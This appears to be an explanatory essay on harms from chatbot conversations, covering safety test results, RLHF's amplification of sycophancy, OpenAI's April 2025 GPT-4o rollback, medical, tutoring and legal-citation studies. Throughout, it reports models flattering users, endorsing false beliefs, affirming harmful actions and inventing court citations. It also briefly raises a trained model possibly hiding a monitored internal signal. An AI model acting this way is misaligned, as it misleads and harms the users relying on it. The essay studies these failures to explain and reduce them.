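A model keeps its training during a conversation because its parameters don't change, but the text it has to continue does. After a hundred messages that treat a delusion as fact, another such message is a likely continuation, and training on short conversations may do little to prevent it. Moore and colleagues studied the chat histories of 19 harmed users, whose conversations averaged about 82 messages.

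Like Anthropic, OpenAI tests for this with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives results for six versions of ChatGPT's models. Each score is the percentage of a model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policy. The tests leave out the product's other safeguards.

| Version | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
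| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Between the June update and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of unacceptable messages about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. The score on OpenAI's standard self-harm test, which grades only the last reply in a fixed conversation, barely changed (93.7% and 93.4%), so a developer relying on that test would have missed the increase. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies when it tried the new version on live users, and it was still investigating the discrepancy at release.

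A model that rarely writes an unacceptable message can still write at least one in many conversations. If a conversation includes 20 messages from the model, and each has an independent 3.3% chance of being unacceptable, only 51% of conversations will have no unacceptable messages. At 9.9%, only 12% will have none. Failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would make both percentages higher, but OpenAI doesn't give the failure rate per conversation.

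The newest results are mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors.

OpenAI has also trained its models to notice risk that builds gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates. A rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first would leave four times as many unsafe replies.

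### Training beyond the first words of a reply

Work from 2024 suggested that safety training could mainly affect the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues compared small open-weight chat models with versions that had not had safety training. The two differed mainly in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of an answer. Refusals tend to open in a few standard ways, so a model can look safe once it has learned those openings. Once a harmful answer had begun, the training did much less to stop it from continuing.

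As a remedy, the same researchers trained a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. This extended the effect of training further into the reply and made the model more robust.

Developers have since begun to test recovery over whole conversations. Anthropic took real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, some of which older Claude models had handled badly, and had newer models continue them. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%. Recovery was much rarer in a similar test of sycophancy, so a model that can return to safe advice about suicide may keep flattering the user.

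Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trains its reasoning models to apply its policies at that stage. This lets the model consider the user's situation before it starts its reply. These changes make the 2024 result a poor default description of current models, but Anthropic's test doesn't repeat the original measurement. It tests whether a model can correct course between messages, not how far into a single message the effect of training extends.

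### What the conversation leaves out

The model has only the user's text and any other information the product supplies, however good its training. If a nurse and a person planning an overdose send the same question about a medicine, the most it can do is ask a clarifying question or answer cautiously.

Some failures occur because the model misreads a message. OpenAI gives the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have treated this as play. More training can help here because the message contains the warning sign.

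Sometimes the warning signs appear in an earlier conversation. For rare, serious cases, OpenAI has a separate model write short notes on these signs, which ChatGPT can use later. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe replies by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. This combines training with a deployment measure, since the model has to learn to use the notes and the product has to supply them.

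The woman on warfarin needs an answer that is accurate and takes her medicines into account. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, as judged by a grading model with web access. OpenAI doesn't attribute the reduction to any one part of training. Fewer errors would help her if she mentioned the warfarin, but if she asked only whether ibuprofen is good for back pain, she would depend on the model to ask what else she takes.

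### Outside tests and the missing outcomes

Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Claude using accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered resources such as a number to call or text, and it held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. These results are useful independent support for the product, but they can't show how much of the behaviour came from training, because claude.ai also has a system prompt and a classifier that displays a crisis banner.

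The company mpathic has clinicians write multi-turn scenarios and grade the replies. This avoids relying on a model for grading, though the people in the scenarios are still invented.

Developers and outsiders both test only the model's reply, not what users do afterward. Developers are better placed to measure that, because they already compare versions on live users. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With a million users on each version, that would be about 1,500 people per group each week, allowing for some false alarms. If most of them answered a follow-up question, the comparison could detect a rise from 20% to 25% in the share who had contacted a professional or a friend. Injuries and deaths would be much rarer, so a comparison of this size probably couldn't show whether the better replies had prevented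 any.

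## How training on preferences can teach a model to agree too much

People often prefer answers that agree with them, so preference fine-tuning can teach a model to endorse a delusion, even though it taught ChatGPT to question one. OLMo 3, for example, gave up correct answers under pressure far more often after preference fine-tuning than before.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the conditions under which training on preferences teaches a model to agree too much. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference fine-tuning that uses a preference model's score as the reward.

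### How a small preference for agreement grows

The developer first asks people to choose between two answers to the same message. Call the message x (including any earlier conversation) and the answers y and y′. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers y:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for giving answer y to message x, and exp(t) means e raised to the power t. This formula turned a score difference of 2 into an 88% preference in the example of the man who feared aircraft. The developer adjusts the rewards until the formula predicts people's recorded choices as well as possible.

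The developer then trains the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its starting point. Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the base model, meaning the model before this training, gives answer y to message x. Write π(y | x) for the same probability after training. The ideal result is the π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the model from the base model. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the trained model's answers, and it is zero if training changed nothing. A larger β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model, which increases the pressure to earn reward.

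This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

So ideal training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(βr). It then divides by Z(x), the average of exp(βr) under the base model, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let g(x, y) measure any behaviour, such as how strongly an answer endorses the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that

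(average of g after training) − (average of g before) = Cov(g(x, y), exp(βr(x, y))) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers. It is positive when answers that show more of the behaviour tend to have larger weights. A behaviour therefore increases exactly when this covariance is positive, even if nobody meant to reward that behaviour.

Suppose the woman on warfarin writes that she is sure ibuprofen is safe for her. The base model agrees with this false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70%. Agreeing answers earn a reward of 0.5 and correcting answers earn 0, so raters would pick the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. At β = 2, an agreeing answer has a weight of exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 and a correcting answer a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52, so the trained model agrees 0.3 × 2.72 / 1.52 = 54% of the time.

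The theorem gives the same increase. When g is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the base model's rate of agreement and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Here the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36. Dividing it by 1.52 gives 0.24, an increase of 24 percentage points.

| β | Weight of an agreeing answer | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% | Starting from 30%, with a penalty of 0.5 on agreement |
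| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% | 2.7% | 30% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% | 6.9% | 30% |

A mild preference among raters can thus produce a model that agrees most of the time. As the fourth column shows, a base model that rarely endorses the false belief is much safer, since training has few agreeing answers to make more common. The penalty works in this example because it removes the whole difference in reward.

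However, a developer who checks only average rewards may wrongly expect training to reduce agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and earn −0.5, while one in ten is charming and earns 2. Correcting answers still earn 0. Agreeing answers now average −0.25, less than correcting ones, and gentle training at β = 0.5 lowers agreement slightly, from 30% to 29%. But training at β = 2 favors the charming answers so heavily that agreement rises to 71%.

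### Why raters might reward agreement

In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training can amplify a bias towards agreement but doesn't create it. The bias comes from the reward, which the developer learned from raters, and depends on how they choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues summarise these choices by the average of ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, a positive average means that agreeing answers get a higher reward on average than correcting ones.

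Raters may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma, Tong and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. The resulting bias needn't favour one side of a debate. The same model can learn to agree with a user who thinks a tax is too high and with another who thinks it is too low.

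If raters partly reward answers that match their own opinions, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the message also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it. It would apply to the thumbs up and thumbs down that chatbot users give in their own conversations, and a developer could avoid it by paying other people to rate the answers.

To test the main theory, the researchers added users' mistakes to factual questions. In one version, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the user disputes the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

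So these reward models favoured correction more often than not. The researchers then optimised for the reward by having a model write several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This selection can have a large effect without retraining. If 30% of answers agree and all of them outscore the rest, the best of four answers will agree 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

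A model also agreed more often after RLHF than before it across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, but the selection experiment is better evidence because it changes only the pressure to earn reward. The formulas assume unlimited comparison data and perfect training, which no developer has. Companies' own reward models may also differ from the public ones. For instance, the Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested hardly changed how often disempowering answers were selected.

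### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI gave a public example of the problem when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

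A change to the reward that looks harmless by itself can reverse the direction of training when it is combined with other changes. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal gives answers that correct the user 0.5 more reward than answers that agree, while user ratings give answers that agree 1 more. If user ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, correction still earns 0.2 more. If they make up two fifths, agreement earns 0.1 more.

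OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. The company had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

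OpenAI released the update because users liked it in an A/B test. Their approval was weak evidence of safety, since the company had just trained the model partly on user approval. If people approve of flattery, a model that flatters more will score well in both training and the test. The expert testers' unease was more informative because it didn't depend on the same ratings.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster, but OpenAI still thought it had to replace the model. It hasn't said how much either step reduced sycophancy or how many people the update harmed.

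OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. Its earlier announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

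Users still didn't have a neutral adviser after an older version of GPT-4o was restored. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study appeared in *Science* in March 2026 with an experiment that wasn't in the 2025 preprint.

The researchers measured how often models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher. The paper's chart suggests this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. On statements about harmful or irresponsible actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time. Both rates exclude answers that took no clear position, which left only about 885 of the 3,027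 advice questions for a typical model.

A third set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The technology news site The Decoder describes one example, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

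The 51% is about what random guessing would produce, because the models had to choose between two verdicts. Distinguishing leniency from poor judgment would also require the models' error rate on posts where the community thought the poster was right. The models date from August 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of the commercial ones.

The experiments with people matter more because they measured how affirmation affects the person who receives it. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read an answer that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards they rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their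 behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of affirmation on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, with formal or friendly answers | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with answers labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

About 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation. This analysis was exploratory, but writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating.

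Participants nevertheless rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted them more, and in the live chat said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce the effect. Telling participants that an answer came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its influence on their judgment. Making the answer more formal didn't help either. This suggests that a label or a change of tone would do little if the content of the advice stayed the same.

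Changing what the model told participants changed their judgments. The researchers assigned the answers at random, so apart from chance, the differences must come from the answers. This is direct evidence that better model behaviour can reduce an interaction harm, and it supports efforts to train models differently. Critics of training-stage fixes can't blame sycophancy on the user alone.

The experiments don't show that training is the best way to achieve the change. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that both live chatbots were GPT-4o with different system-level instructions. One had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. These instructions are a deployment measure, but participants saw only the resulting text, so a retrained model that wrote the same replies should have had the same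 effect.

The critical chatbot also wasn't an honest adviser, because it had to find fault with everyone. The live chats were about deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiment had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so the figures measure the difference between two extremes. If retraining turned 17 in every 100 affirming conversations into critical ones, and each change had the full effect found in the live chat, average willingness to repair a conflict would rise by only about 0.08 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiment measured people once, straight after a single chat.

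### Warmer models make more mistakes

A developer can also make a model more sycophantic without asking anyone to compare answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's answers in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

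The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average and by 8.6 on medical questions. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average in its main analysis.) The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

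Someone who is frightened about bleeding and hopes ibuprofen is safe might therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question in an exam. Standard tests could easily miss this, because the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and, except for the smallest model, did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics.

Warmth itself seems to cause the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models gave shorter answers, but a 7-point difference in errors remained after adjusting for length. The cold and warm answers may still have differed in ways other than warmth.

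Using a system prompt to instruct a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Training isn't always more harmful than prompting, though. With some models and prompts, accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

Preference data may not fully explain these results, because sycophancy increased even though the researchers added no new preference comparisons. Earlier preference fine-tuning may still have contributed, since the models had already been through ordinary chatbot training. One possible reason for the increase is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns to write warmly also learns to avoid disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they haven't tested this.

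Cheng and colleagues found that a friendlier tone didn't change how strongly an answer influenced people when its position stayed the same. In the warmth experiments, however, training a model for a friendlier tone changed the position.

### Can preference comparisons be repaired?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Quan Cheng argues that sycophancy is built into training on preferences. A rater who picks the better of two answers has to reduce accuracy, kindness, usefulness and other qualities to one choice. Agreement is easy to detect and tends to correlate with perceived quality, so the model learns it as a shortcut. Cheng argues that no amount of preference data can solve this.

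More data from the same biased raters wouldn't help, since it would only measure their bias more precisely. But training on preferences doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy, because the outcome depends on which answers win the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues found that optimising the reward reduced agreement with false beliefs on prompts where the reward favoured correction. Blank and colleagues nearly eliminated OLMo 3's sycophancy while still training on comparisons, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

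Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a belief known to be false. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing this agreement is λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. The penalty is 0.5 in the first warfarin example. It is 0.88 at β = 2 in the example with a few charming answers, even though agreement had a lower average reward there before the penalty. Among models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce.

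The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but the rate stays at its original 30%. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so a developer would probably use one for all of them. Suppose agreement earns an extra reward of 1 on half the prompts and nothing extra on the rest. At β = 2, a penalty of 0.6 keeps the average near 30%, but the model agrees 49% of the time on the first half and 11% on the second.

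The developer also needs to detect agreement and know when the user is wrong. If the software penalised all agreement, a model that endorsed a correct belief 90% of the time would do so only 77% of the time at β = 2 with a penalty of 0.5. A model might also learn to imply agreement in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected among answers.

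Newer experiments have reduced sycophancy through training. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the reward into five parts: resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement, and being factually correct. They wanted the model to change its answer when it gets new evidence but not when the user merely insists. Sycophancy fell in all five models they trained. On a separate test where the user suggests an answer, it fell by up to 17 percentage points, although training hadn't included that kind of pressure.

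Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that penalising a model for relying on its internal sycophancy signal worked in models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and preserved their general abilities. Because the penalty doesn't apply to agreement itself, it should be less likely to discourage a model from agreeing with a user who is right. A model trained this way might hide the signal that the developer monitors instead of relying on it less, but in the sycophancy experiments a newly fitted detector could still find it.

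These are good reasons to think preference training can be repaired, but weaker evidence that developers have repaired it for people seeking personal advice. Factual questions have known answers, so developers can check whether a model that disagrees with a user is correcting a mistake or just being contrary. But when a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding, even careful raters may disagree, and the model has heard only his side.

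Quan Cheng would rely more on written prohibitions, which he thinks are easier to check than preferences. He points to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. This could reduce the influence of raters who like flattery. But "don't state that Paris is in Germany" is much easier to check than "don't be too supportive", because the second rule requires a judgment about how much support is appropriate. The model that grades compliance could also favour agreement, and the covariance theorem applies to its scores as much as to human ones. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its April 2025 update, but this didn't help because neither the combined reward nor the release tests enforced the principle well enough.

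People also rate an answer before they have lived with its consequences, a weakness that rewards based on later outcomes would address. Claude users gave low ratings once they regretted acting on its guidance, so asking again after a week might reveal some bad advice. But users who have adopted a false belief might still be satisfied a week later. OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it gave no results.

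Users' later satisfaction would also be a poor measure of advice about conflicts. A user who never apologises may remain pleased with the chatbot that told him he was right. To find out whether the advice was good, the developer would have to ask the other person in the conflict, who may not know a chatbot was involved.

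## When people misjudge or misuse what the model tells them

An accurate model that doesn't flatter its users can still leave them no better off. A patient may leave out an important symptom or overlook the one good suggestion among several. A student may copy a correct answer without learning how to find it. A user who trusts a wrong answer may pass the error on to someone else, such as a judge.

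### Where medical advice got lost

In February 2026 *Nature Medicine* published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial of chatbots as a source of medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

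The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
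| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group (43% overall), but they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a control-group rate of up to about 48%.

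Out of 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 when given the whole scenario and in about 69 when a participant described it. Fewer than 35 of the participants' final answers included one. So roughly 26 cases went wrong before the model made its suggestions, and at least 34 went wrong afterwards.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

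The later losses have more to do with how people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

Many participants therefore relied on the chatbot too little when it was right. The woman who took twice the daily limit of paracetamol had the same problem, since the correct limit was on her screen but didn't affect what she did. A general warning to distrust chatbots could make this worse.

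For a patient's health, choosing the right course of action matters more than naming the condition, because someone with a headache can call an ambulance without knowing the cause. The chatbots had no detectable effect on how often participants chose the right course of action, though the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The models' own advice was right only 56% of the time, so even participants who followed it perfectly would have gained only about 13 points. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining an illness, and people in real pain might describe their symptoms more or less carefully than they did.

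Training could still do much to improve these results. A developer could train a model to ask about missing symptoms, as doctors do, and to say which of its suggestions is most likely. But giving the model more medical knowledge would, on its own, have done little to help the participants who never fully described their symptoms.

### Tests without real users missed the problem

Standard tests wouldn't have revealed any of this to a developer. On medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models mostly reached the pass mark of 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%.

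Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulated users only where experiments with people have validated them, and this simulation failed that check. The medical trial is a good reason not to use simulated users to predict what real people will do with an answer. It doesn't refute the tests in which Anthropic and OpenAI simulate conversations about suicide, because those test what the model writes.

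The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since released much better models. But the older models already scored 95% on naming conditions when working alone, so more knowledge could raise that score only a little. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether newer models would help real users more or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people can do with it.

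### One model as a chatbot and as a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested a change in the product more directly, through a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

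One group of students practised with a plain chatbot. A second used the same model with teacher-written instructions that made it act as a tutor, giving hints but not the answer. A third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam on the material without help. The table uses results reported by the American broadcaster KQED, with the score of the group without AI set at 100.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Exam result without help |
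| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Both AI groups used the same model, so its training can't explain the difference between them. The researchers also tested what students could do afterwards without the model. The trial is therefore close to a direct test of a deployment measure, and is better evidence than most for either kind of fix. It is still imperfect, because the teachers' instructions may have made the tutor's mathematics more accurate as well as stopping it from giving away answers.

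The tutor's instructions removed the harm but didn't help students learn more than they would have alone. Anyone who looked only at the practice results would have concluded that the tutor more than doubled learning and that the plain chatbot helped too. The students seem to have made a similar mistake. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned.

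A developer could train a model to withhold answers from everyone, but that model would be useless to an engineer who needs a quick result. Whether a hint or an answer is better depends on why the person is asking, which a school knows and the developer doesn't. Relying on schools means teachers have to write the model's instructions, and students can still open a plain chatbot at home.

The model in this trial is now three years old. A current model would make fewer errors in school mathematics, but that might not protect students, because they have even less reason to work a problem out if the chatbot is always right. The title of an April 2026 paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, points to the same kind of skill loss.

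### Invented citations in court

Students can fail to learn from a chatbot even when all its answers are correct. Other harms require both a false output and a human mistake, as when someone files an invented court citation without checking it.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline. The claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

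Asking AI to check its own work may not help. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, 14 of the 60 decisions that a lawyer cited in one brief didn't exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) explains that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response included another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

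Judges and their staff make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent decision and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. An appeals court took the case away from the judge in October 2026.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. In some of these decisions, nobody confirmed the use of AI. The count was 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Like other incident counts, this one can't show how often the harm happens. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

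Most of the people in these records aren't lawyers. The legal data company Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries in the database in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 lawyers. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that in a separate review of Canadian decisions, 83% involved self-represented people. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court has noticed that such people now file better-written documents with more fictitious references, which judges have to check one by one. AI may therefore help people present their cases while wasting the court's time.

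### Are better models solving the problem?

Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If he is right, developers have reduced this harm at the source, although the improvement could come from web search and other product features as well as training.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but Robert gives only 117 for the fourth quarter up to then. Some of the additions must be older decisions, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise. For Canada, the database that Droit-inc cites had 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for the first nine months of 2026, so the quarterly rate nearly doubled. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations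 Tracker* that he was wrong to expect better technology to end the problem by now. His 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases.

Tests of the models themselves are more encouraging. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis in which researchers tested 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026 on prompts that had exposed faults in earlier models. The newer models almost never invented a source. However, they approved of users' preferences more often, so the improvement didn't extend to sycophancy. The analysis hasn't been peer reviewed.

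Invented references in scientific papers have become more common. In PubMed, a database of medical and life sciences research, 1 in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained them, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023, according to a Columbia University study described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*. Yin (2026) estimates in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that papers from 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references, and finds that preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

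These results are compatible if more people use AI to write papers and some of them use older models. Papers can also take months to appear, so those published in early 2026 may have been written with models from 2025.

Models can still hallucinate when they look up real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools with this feature hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyers may reasonably expect a specialised product to be reliable, which makes its remaining errors easier to miss.

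### Matching confidence to accuracy

Users over-rely on a model when they overestimate how often its answers are right. A user who is 95% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time will act on too many of them. In the medical trial, participants often made the opposite mistake and dropped correct suggestions.

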